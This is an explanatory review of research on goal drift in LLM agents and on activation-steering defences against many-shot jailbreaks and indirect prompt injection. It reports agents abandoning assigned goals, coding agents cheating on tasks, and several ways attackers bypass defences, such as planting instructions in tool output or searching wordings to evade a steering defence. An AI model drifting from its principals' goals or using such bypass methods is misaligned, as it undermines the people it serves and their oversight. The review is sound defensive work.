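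The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system message stated the goal plainly and the agents faced pressure alone, drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the assigned goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. A more forceful system message, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated this drift.

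The forceful message was not enough to prevent drift in the goal-switching tests. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, some of which had 64 such steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Agents often bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones.

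Arike and colleagues suggest that an agent that faces pressure but no change of goal can stay on course by repeating its own earlier good choices. If its goal changes, the same habit works against it. In-context learning from the agent's history can therefore protect or undermine a goal, and a developer who weakened that learning might lose some of the protection.

If each past purchase counts as a shot, the belief equation of Bigelow and colleagues shows roughly how this could work. With the illustrative constants used earlier (a starting point of −6, an update rate of 1 and a discount of 0.5), 25 profit-seeking purchases bring the log odds of another to −1, a probability of 27%. Eleven more raise the probability to 50%. If the agent instead follows the first 25 with nine low-emission purchases, and each cancels one profit-seeking purchase, the probability falls to 12%. A few early choices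 can therefore send two runs of the same agent in opposite directions. A drifting agent keeps adding shots through its own purchases, whereas the attacker in many-shot jailbreaking fixes the number of harmful shots in advance.

### Distance from the instruction or exposure to past behaviour

A long history puts the agent's instruction far back in the context and also supplies examples of the wrong behaviour. Arike and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which effect matters more.

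To test the effect of distance, they replaced the whole profit-seeking phase with a single user message made of one token repeated to the length of the original history. The agent then faced the usual pressure. Apart from Haiku's score for inaction, drift was much lower than with the real history, and it grew little as the filler became longer.

To test exposure, Arike and colleagues kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with sentences of random characters. The agents drifted more when the history contained more of these meaningless outputs, and the models that had drifted most in the original tests tended to drift most here too. This supports the *pattern-matching hypothesis* that drift comes from continuing the behaviour in the context rather than from distance. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they call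 the evidence only suggestive.

The condition is also very artificial. An agent that copies random characters can't call its tools, so it buys nothing and gets the maximum drift score even if its goal hasn't changed. The noise also replaced the tool results, which an agent would normally use to track its position. A fairer test would compare two histories of equal length, one of low-emission trades and the other of profit-seeking trades.

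In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later accuracy. The models kept a running total, looking up one number at each turn and adding it. The researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, while keeping the length and format of the history the same. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it has the same origin as in-context learning, since in both cases the model produces a likely continuation of its context.

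This experiment measured wrong sums rather than wrong goals, but it separates the effect of length from the effect of content much more cleanly than the random characters do. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were an exception, keeping the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to give the right answer rather than the most likely continuation, or that the models may have depended less on earlier turns because the software removed their old reasoning from the history.

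### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Newer models largely resist the direct pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran seven newer models or variants through the trading simulation for 30 steps, with profit as the assigned goal. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted, while the older GPT-4o-mini did.

The researchers then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, with that history in its context. Many models that had resisted pressure now continued the drift. The researchers' main score is roughly the share of the portfolio held in the wrong stocks, and unlike the cumulative score of Arike and colleagues, it returns to zero if the agent recovers. The table combines this test with two others. In the goal-reversal test, the researchers changed the goal in the system message from profit to low emissions halfway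 through a model's own run. In the last test, a user message directly contradicted the system message.

| Model | Recovers from inherited drift | Adopts the reversed goal | Follows the system message over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Partly | Yes | More than without thinking |
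| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not fully | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | Often |

Obedience to the system message predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B ranked third on obedience but was among the worst at recovering. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually sided with the user, yet it adopted the reversed goal without difficulty. Reasoning usually helped, but not always. In a harder takeover test, GPT-4o-mini failed to switch back properly after pursuing low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 steps. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

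Most of the other models in that test recognised the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system message told the agent to use the whole budget. It looks more like a failure to sell old holdings than like copying, since the old decisions remained in the portfolio as well as in the context. Giving a new agent the same portfolio without the history would show how much the history contributed. The pressure takeovers all continued from a single GPT-4o-mini run, so another history might give different results.

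Inherited drift was weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered a hospital's emergency queue. They were told to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. After taking over from a drifting agent, only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift in the pressure test, and only Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the goal-switching test. Menon and colleagues suspect that the task was easier because it amounts to sorting a list. The models' own values may also have affected the results, and many people would prefer putting the sickest first to the assigned goal.

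A model's values affect its drift more clearly in coding. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule in the system message and 12 programming tasks in random order. Comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule to breaking it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it drifted little. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke some rules when the code contained such comments, but rarely did otherwise. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, so training had not given all the models the same preferences.

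Each new task added more hostile comments and more of the agent's own code, so we can't tell from the rising violation rates which of them caused the drift. Saebo and colleagues' results extend the evidence for goal drift to realistic programming work, but they did not test inherited histories, so their results do not replicate the takeover effect.

### Restating the goal

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction, which puts the goal close to the next action but doesn't change how much the model learns from its past actions. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in simulated customer-service conversations where the tested models played customers with fixed goals. The researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured *divergence*, the difference between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. They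 also had a separate model score the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the goal.

| Model | Divergence without reminders | With reminders | Score without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The reminders reduced divergence by 6 to 12% and raised the scores by 16 to 27%, but most of the divergence remained.

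Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. In a separate eight-turn writing task, they fitted the change in divergence from one turn to the next as a + bD, where D is the current divergence. They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was about −1 with or without reminders. But b would also be about −1 if each turn's divergence were unrelated to the previous one, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The fit therefore gives little evidence of such a force. Reminders lowered the estimated stable level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

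A clearer instruction at the start can also help, because some apparent drift is uncertainty about what the instruction requires. Menon and colleagues added a sentence to the system message saying that the budget included stocks the agent already held. With that sentence, GPT-5-mini's adherence after a takeover went from imperfect to consistently perfect. The other models improved slightly or not at all, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got marginally worse.

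### Trimming and summarising the history

Trimming the context removes the examples themselves. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, and the smaller this window was, the longer their models stayed accurate. In the belief equation, the window caps the total evidence, so with the same illustrative constants, keeping 16 turns would limit the probability of the unwanted behaviour to 12%.

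The method suited their task because a running total needs only the last total and the next number. Most agents need more of their history than that. *STAPO* (2026) describes a small agent in a simulated house that had to examine a CD under a desk lamp. It looked at the same CD twice in a row although nothing had changed, and later went back to a desk it had already visited. The agent still had its history available but used it poorly. A method that made the agent discount its history could cause the same kind of failure.

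Summaries preserve some of what an agent needs much better than the rest. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed coding agents whose task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the user's feature requirements, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

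The agents' progress suffered less. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores barely changed whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, largely because the agents could reread the files they had written. On one benchmark, however, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) collects users' reports of coding agents that, after compaction, revived approaches the user had rejected, redid finished work and mixed up who had said what.

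Salle and colleagues also found that cheating began before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't explain how it started. They did not measure whether a summary breaks a bad habit. For the fund manager, a summary might help if it listed the current holdings without repeating the profit-seeking decisions behind them and the software kept the original instruction word for word. A summary that described the fund as pursuing a profit strategy could make the drift worse by presenting past behaviour as a goal.

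### Marking who wrote which turns

An agent that takes over from another could treat the inherited turns as a record of someone else's work if it knew who wrote them. Models can't reliably work this out for themselves. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected inserted text that contradicted its preferences in only 9 to 35% of cases. The software that runs the agents could label each turn with its author.

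Arike and colleagues found weak evidence that a model's goal drift depends on which model wrote the history it continues. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own. Sonnet never drifted through action when it continued its own histories, but it did with some written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and they may reflect the quality of the histories rather than which model wrote them, since Sonnet's contained more reminders of the goal.

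Neither Arike and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues tested labels as a remedy. Labels might help with inherited drift, but they are less useful against a habit the agent formed itself. In the goal-reversal test, standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal after reading only their own earlier turns, which an accurate label would have identified as theirs.

### Limiting movement along a persona direction

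A model can also drift away from its usual helpful character during a conversation (*persona drift*). Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. They subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average during the models' ordinary behaviour. A model's position along the resulting direction, the *Assistant Axis*, measures how close it is to its usual character.

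Simulated conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature moved all three models far along the axis, while coding and writing conversations moved them only slightly. A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, which explained 53 to 77% of the variation. Persona drift therefore seems to depend less on accumulated history than goal drift does, although earlier turns also influence what the user says next.

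To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues use *activation capping*:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis and τ (tau) is the lowest position allowed along it. If v has length 1 and τ = 5, an activation at 3 moves up to 5, while one at 7 does not move. The researchers set τ near the average position of the ordinary assistant and applied the cap in 8 of 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that gave the models a harmful persona, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

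Once an activation is below the limit, further evidence that acts through this direction can't move it lower at the capped layers. In that respect, capping is more like a limit on learning than a fixed push. However, Lu and colleagues did not vary the number of examples, so they did not test whether behaviour also stops changing.

The main experiments also did not include an agent with a drifting goal, and there is little reason to expect this axis to help one. A fund manager can buy the wrong stocks while remaining polite, professional and entirely in character. Ordinary coding conversations barely moved the models along the axis, so the cap would seldom correct much. A developer would need a direction that separated the assigned goal from its rival, and a new one whenever the goal changed.

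### Why an agent's own history is hard to discount

Other methods act more directly on how strongly a model responds to parts of its prompt. Zeng and colleagues scale the influence of chosen text; He, Xu and colleagues change the write strength β for each token; and Shapira and colleagues remove weights involved in updating. None of them tested an agent with an assigned goal and a long record of its own actions. Split-softmax, which Li and colleagues used to maintain attention to the system message in long conversations, comes closest, but those conversations were dialogues rather than agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues' sliding window limits the evidence from past turns, but they tested it on sums.

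Goal drift would be a harder test for these methods than many-shot jailbreaking. A defence can completely suppress an attacker's invented exchanges because the model needs nothing in them, but an agent needs its history to know what it owns, what it has tried and what happened. The same words in that history are often both a fact and an example. "Bought 500 shares of an oil company" records what is in the fund manager's portfolio and is also another example of buying for profit. If a developer reduces that line's influence to a quarter, the agent may be less inclined to buy more oil stocks, but also less likely to remember that it has some to sell. Failing to sell was already the more common form of drift in the trading simulation.

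Checking the source doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent's past actions are authentic but have no authority to change its goal. A record of buying for profit is good evidence about the portfolio, but it doesn't show that the owners now want a different goal. A suitable control would therefore let the agent learn about the world from its history while limiting how much that history affects which goal it pursues.

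A researcher could test such a control in the trading simulation by varying the number of past profit-seeking trades while keeping the current portfolio the same. For each number of trades, the researcher would measure the log odds of another profit-seeking purchase and how accurately the agent reports its holdings and past results. A successful control would make the log odds depend less on the number of past trades without making the reports less accurate. The test should also include histories of good conduct, because an agent less influenced by its past mistakes may also be less protected by its past good choices.

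## How well steering the output holds up

In the belief equation, enough harmful shots overcome any fixed push. Ackerman and Panickssery also failed to stop many-shot jailbreaking with steering vectors unless they made the vectors strong enough to disrupt the model. But a better vector might withstand any realistic prompt, and the push doesn't have to be fixed. Newer methods train the vector, vary its strength with the input, or apply it only to text that the model should not obey.

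### Training a vector on pairs of answers

The difference-in-means method computes a vector by comparing activations, without testing how the vector changes the model's answers. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead train the vector using its effect on those answers. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses 72 requests for each concept, each paired with an ordinary answer y and an answer y′ that includes the concept. For online gambling, for example, one y′ lists the noble houses of a fantasy series using terms from cards and slot machines.

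During training, RePS adds the vector to the model's activations at a randomly chosen positive strength and adjusts it to increase

Δ = (ω / |y′|)·log p(y′) − (1 / |y|)·log p(y)

Here |y| and |y′| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. The weight ω is the gap between the unsteered model's log probabilities for y and y′, with a minimum of 1, so answers that the model would almost never write without steering count for more. RePS also trains the opposite case, in which it removes the activation's component along the vector and rewards the ordinary answer.

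To test the vectors, a language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 on including the concept, answering the request and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade makes it low. On Gemma-2-9B, a difference-in-means vector scored 0.32, a RePS vector 0.89 and a written instruction 1.08. The instruction also scored higher on the larger Gemma-3-27B, by 1.55 to 1.27. Training therefore makes a much better vector, but a prompt is still the better way to add a concept when nobody is trying to counteract it.

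### A fixed push against 200 shots

The order changed when users worked against the instruction. Wu and colleagues trained vectors for 20 format rules, such as writing only in capitals, ending with hashtags or answering in Spanish. They then used either a system prompt or the vector, added at negative strength, to suppress each format while the user asked for it. In a harder version, the user also told the model to ignore instructions against the format. Scores again run from 0 to 2, and higher means better suppression.

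| Model and test | System prompt before the request | System prompt after the request | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, format requested | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, with the attack | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-27B, format requested | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-3-27B, with the attack | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Wu and colleagues also ran a many-shot attack on Gemma-3-12B, with up to 200 questions answered in the forbidden format. They added the vector only to the last 100 tokens of the prompt and to the reply. As the number of shots grew, the vector suppressed the format much better than a system prompt at the start, and about as well as one at the end. Extra shots did not further reduce fluency or how well the replies answered the question. The paper supports only for prompts at the start the claim on Wu and colleagues' conference poster that intervention outperforms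 system prompts as the context grows. A drawback of putting the prompt at the end was that the model sometimes repeated it to the user.

This is the best evidence that a fixed push can withstand a long attack, and it is compatible with the belief equation. With the constants from the earlier fixed-shift example (a starting point of −6, an update rate of 1 and a discount of 0.5), 200 shots supply evidence of 14.1, and a shift of about −11 would keep the behaviour's probability below 5%. That is less than four times the example's shift of −3, so a strong vector might be enough, but the same vector would fail with a few hundred more shots.

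The test provides limited evidence about safety for two reasons. The suppressed behaviours were harmless formats, which safety training does not discourage, and no shot contained dangerous content. The attack text also included a command to ignore earlier and later instructions, which directly targets a written system prompt but not a vector. The vectors worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and replies in another language, but less well against the passive voice and the past tense.

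### When the push grows with the attack

In Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, the steering strength is a learned function of the activation instead of a constant:

h ← h + (c·h + c₀)·d

The direction d has length 1 and comes from labelled examples, as in ordinary steering. The *sensing vector* c and the constant c₀ are learned separately for each layer. If c is zero, the formula reduces to a fixed push of c₀.

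The rest of the argument follows from the formula. Suppose that d points towards compliance with harmful requests and that c happens to equal −k·d, where k is a number between 0 and 1. The activation's position along d is then

d·h (after) = (1 − k)·(d·h before) + c₀

If the log odds of a harmful answer follow this position, as the belief equation assumes, steering changes them to

L = (1 − k)·b + c₀ + (1 − k)·γN^(1−α)

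A push that grows in proportion to the attack lowers the update rate from γ to (1 − k)·γ instead of adding a fixed shift. Under the definitions used here, it therefore counts as steering the learning, even though it works by adding a vector. It can also be more selective than a lower update rate for the whole prompt, because it dampens only evidence that acts through d. The labels in a set of film reviews, for example, should mostly act through other directions, so the push should have little effect on what the model learns from them.

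Very large pushes make a model incoherent, so in practice the push needs a limit. The table uses the same constants as before and compares a constant shift of −9 with a growing push with k = 0.8. Here c₀ is −4.8, so the growing push is zero when there are no shots. The last column limits the size of the growing push to 9.

| Shots | No steering | Constant shift of −9 | Growing push | Growing push, at most 9 |
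|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −15 | −6 | −6 |
| 36 | 0 | −9 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| 100 | 4 | −5 | −4 | −4 |
| 225 | 9 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 900 | 24 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Without a limit on the size of the push, the tipping point moves from 36 shots to 900. With the limit, it moves to only 225, the same as with the constant shift. A limited push that varies with the prompt therefore can't withstand more shots than a constant push of the same maximum size, though it has the advantage of not affecting ordinary prompts. Activation capping instead limits the activation's position and allows the push to be as large as that requires.

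### AdaSteer

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, apply this idea to jailbreaks, with two directions. The rejection direction is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, minus the average for harmful requests that it answered. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmless requests that the model answered, minus the same average for answered harmful ones. For a new prompt, AdaSteer measures the activation's position along each direction and sets two strengths:

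λᵣ = wᵣ·(position along rejection) + bᵣ

λ_c = w_c·(position along harmlessness) + b_c

The second position is along the harmfulness direction and, by this definition, increases as prompts become more harmless. AdaSteer then adds λᵣ times a vector for refusal and λ_c times a vector for compliance. Zhao and colleagues fit the constants to prompts for which they had measured how much steering it takes to change the model's response, then adjusted them on a separate validation set. To find the directions, they needed only 5 to 15 answered harmful requests per model, plus equal numbers of refused and harmless ones.

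The rejection direction alone doesn't reliably separate ordinary requests from attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary requests had an average position of −51 along it, further from refusal than the −26 average for prompts from one automated attack, but both got about the same push towards refusal (0.09 and 0.08). The other direction pushed the ordinary requests towards compliance by 0.22 and the attack prompts by only 0.01.

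The next table gives the average share of attacks stopped across seven kinds of jailbreak, including role play, ciphers and translation into languages that are rare in training data. Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical are earlier steering methods.

| Model | No steering | Jailbreak Antidote | Surgical | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 77% | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 70% | 40% | 92% |
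| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 42% | 79% | 86% |

(Zhao and colleagues report an average of 38% for Llama without steering, but their seven separate figures average 45%.) AdaSteer also did little damage to ordinary use. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the models answered in full rose from 94% to 98% on Llama and from 86% to 93% on Gemma, and fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen.

None of the seven attacks was many-shot jailbreaking, so nobody has measured whether AdaSteer's push stays strong enough as the number of shots grows. It may not, for two reasons. First, Zhao and colleagues put upper and lower limits on both strengths, because extreme values can break the model's output, so the push becomes a fixed shift once an attack is strong enough. Second, many-shot prompts may appear less harmful than they are along AdaSteer's harmfulness direction. In the SafeEnd experiments, Chen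 and colleagues found that a harmful request moved towards the harmless prompts in activation space as shots accumulated. If the same thing happened along the harmfulness direction, AdaSteer would push harder towards compliance as the attack got longer.

### Learning the strength from examples

Hsu and colleagues learn the sensing vectors instead of deriving the strength from measured positions. They freeze the model's weights and train the vectors so that the steered model predicts ten example replies for each task. They tested the method on 11 tasks, with 50 prompts for each, and compared it with fixed steering along the same directions.

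| Model | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 88.0% |

Learned strengths helped mostly on complicated tasks. Accuracy on school mathematics, where steering had to bring out step-by-step reasoning, averaged 76% with learned strengths and 42% with a fixed one. On refusing toxic requests, a fixed strength did just as well (95.0% against 94.5%). Learned strengths were better at making models answer harmful requests, raising the success rate from 62% to 80%. Anyone with access to a model's internals can therefore use the method to remove its safeguards.

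Training does not ensure that c will resemble −k·d. The method learns whatever strengths reproduce the example replies, and these could amplify the effect of a long attack as easily as dampen it. A developer who wants damping would probably have to include many-shot prompts of different lengths among the examples. Hsu and colleagues did not test the method against a long attack of this kind.

Varying the steering strength does not always help. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of learning a separate strength for each token and found negligible gains. Hsu and colleagues found that an earlier method, which scales a fixed push by a detector's output, did about as well as a constant push or worse. They suggest that such a detector learns when to steer but not how much steering works best.

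### Steering only the text a model should not obey

An agent that reads web pages and emails can come across instructions planted by an attacker, a problem known as *indirect prompt injection*. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, defends against it with a constant push on every token that comes from a tool, applied as the model reads it:

h ← ‖h‖ · (h − s·d) / ‖h − s·d‖

The direction d comes from pairs of cases that differ in whether the model follows the planted instruction, and s is a constant strength. The formula rotates the activation away from d without changing its length. It is not applied to the user's request or the model's reply. The method requires knowing which text came from a tool, but not whether that text contains an attack.

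Russinovich accepted a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow planted instructions less often. Adding it also had to make the model follow them more often, except on Gemma-4-31B, which already followed them every time. These checks matter because a direction can separate attacks from ordinary text without controlling the model's behaviour. One rejected direction separated them cleanly, but steering along it left attack success at 30%.

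The main test used 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks completed, relative to the undefended model.

| Model | Attacks succeed, undefended | Attacks succeed, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
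| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Some competing defences blocked more attacks but left the agent able to complete fewer tasks. PIGuard, a filter that deletes suspicious tool output, let only 1.1% of attacks through on gpt-oss-20b, but the agent completed only 58% of the tasks it could do before.

CounterSteer applies a push of constant size to each untrusted token, so an attacker who plants more text triggers more pushes. This would not happen with a vector that acts only at the end of the prompt. If each push weakens what later tokens take from that piece of text, the effect would resemble a lower update rate for untrusted content. This is a conjecture, because Russinovich did not vary the number of planted examples.

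CounterSteer works well when an attacker plants an instruction to make the agent call a different tool, such as one that sends an email, but much less well when the agent makes a legitimate call and the attacker only wants to change a detail, such as an address. Simple classifiers could not predict from the activations in the prompt whether the model would adopt the attacker's value. They could do so only once the model was writing that value. By then the model had often quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning, where CounterSteer does not act. Steering the model's reply as well made almost no difference, with 4 of 65 attacks succeeding, compared with 5 without it.

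### Uneven results and damaged answers

A method that works on one model may do nothing on another. In the AdaSteer comparison, Surgical raised the share of attacks stopped on Gemma-2 from 30% to 79% but left Qwen2.5 no safer. Russinovich found that a direction representing how strongly text resembles a user's message affected attacks on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran larger tests, on up to 36 models from 14 families. They tested function vectors, the closely related task vectors, and DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of different layers. Many models did not improve and some got worse. On one test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the accuracy of the first Llama model from 26% to 32%, made no difference to Llama 3 8B, and lowered the score of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. These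 results show that success on a few models is weak evidence about the rest, but they don't show how often refusal vectors fail, because none of the three methods is a safety method.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of model. Wu and colleagues applied a RePS vector to Gemma-2-9B, and it scored 0.95 against the attack on format rules at layer 20 but 0.52 at layer 31.

Steering at high strength also ruins fluency. When Wu and colleagues applied a large multiple of a vector for positive sentiment and asked the model which herbs can be dried, it replied with phrases about joy and sunshine and named no herbs. A vector trained in the usual way, to predict the example replies, produced little more than scattered words and commas.

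Refusal vectors can also worsen answers to harmless requests long before the text becomes garbled. When Zhao and colleagues removed AdaSteer's push towards compliance, it still stopped about 92% of attacks on all three models. But Llama fully answered only 74% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, and Qwen 80%. On ordinary requests, Gemma's win rate against the original model's replies fell to 33%, where 50% means equal quality.

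CounterSteer similarly hurts performance when the useful material is inside the steered text. When test questions were placed there, gpt-oss-20b did as well as before on school mathematics, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points and its score for following precise instructions fell by 15.2. Part of the harm comes from disturbing the activations at all, because two random vectors of the same size damaged performance on ordinary tasks more than the fitted one did.

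### Models that recover from steering

As a steered model writes, its reply becomes part of its input, and that text can counteract the vector. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then, with the steering still on, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly correct explanation.

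Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of its steered replies. In 3.8% of all its steered replies it recovered, meaning that its last attempt was better than its first. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, recovered in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. Steering with vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

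To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of off-topic replies to the same model without steering. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, so the model doesn't have to detect the steering vector. Its corrections succeeded about 95% of the time without steering and about half the time with it.

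A second experiment examined how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. It used 447 of the recoveries and scored steered text in three contexts. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that opposes the steering. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, which is some evidence for an internal process.

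A recovery rate of 3.8% would not make steering useless, and McKenzie and colleagues steered models only towards irrelevant topics. They leave open whether models also recover when steered towards refusal. The more worrying result for a defender is that the recovery rate rose to 14.8% when a sentence in the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic. An attacker could add a similar sentence to a harmful request, so that the model treats its steered refusal as a digression.

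It is also unclear whether resistance grows with model size. McKenzie and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from differences in design and training. They cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues, in which Contrastive Activation Addition became less effective in larger Llama 2 models. An informal test in the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* also suggests that larger models resist more. When Gemma 3 models were steered to say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl, the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. But the test used a crude vector and a handful of questions, and larger models may just store facts more robustly. CounterSteer is evidence against the trend, since it worked well on GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model it was tested on, with about 106 billion weights. In a test with web pages, it cut the success rate of attacks that alter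 details from 81% to 2%.

### Access, cost and attackers who adapt

Both kinds of steering usually require access to the model's internals. A company that can use a model only through an API can't add a vector, change attention weights or lower a write strength. It can still add text, such as SafeEnd's refusal or reminders of the goal. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights during training, but the resulting model runs like any other.

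Neither kind of method clearly needs less computing. Training a RePS vector takes 5 to 8 minutes per concept. Learning the sensing vectors for Llama-3.1-8B took just over 3 minutes per task, while searching for a good fixed strength took 65 minutes. Fitting CounterSteer takes one to about two hours on a machine with several graphics processors, and testing the result takes longer. Once fitted, the push had no measurable effect on speed. Among methods that change how a model uses its prompt, V-Steer also runs at normal speed, but steering the attention weights is slower.

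The methods differ more in how hard people have tried to break them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a defence have bypassed published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Of the steering methods described above, only CounterSteer has faced such attackers. Wu and colleagues used attacks written to defeat system prompts, Zhao and colleagues report no attack designed against AdaSteer, and Hsu and colleagues tested no attacks on their method. Among the methods that act on attention, Attention Sharpening also faced an adaptive attack.

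CounterSteer held up fairly well. One attacker rewrote its planted text over six rounds in response to the defended agent's behaviour. CounterSteer cut its success rate from 67% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. When Russinovich gave an attacker the exact vector and strength, the attacks worked in 2 of 52 cases. A search over 24 wordings was more damaging. It found a wording that made the agent call the wrong tool in only 3 of 18 cases, but one that altered a detail in 13 of 18. The search for altered details succeeded in all 18 cases without a defence, and in only one against SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model. No adaptive attack has been tested on GLM-4.5-Air or Gemma-4-31B.

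Russinovich argues that when the push is always on, there is no detection decision for an attacker to manipulate. AdaSteer lacks that protection because the prompt determines how strongly it pushes. An attacker who knew its two directions could search for wording that makes a harmful request look harmless to AdaSteer, which would then push less towards refusal and more towards compliance.
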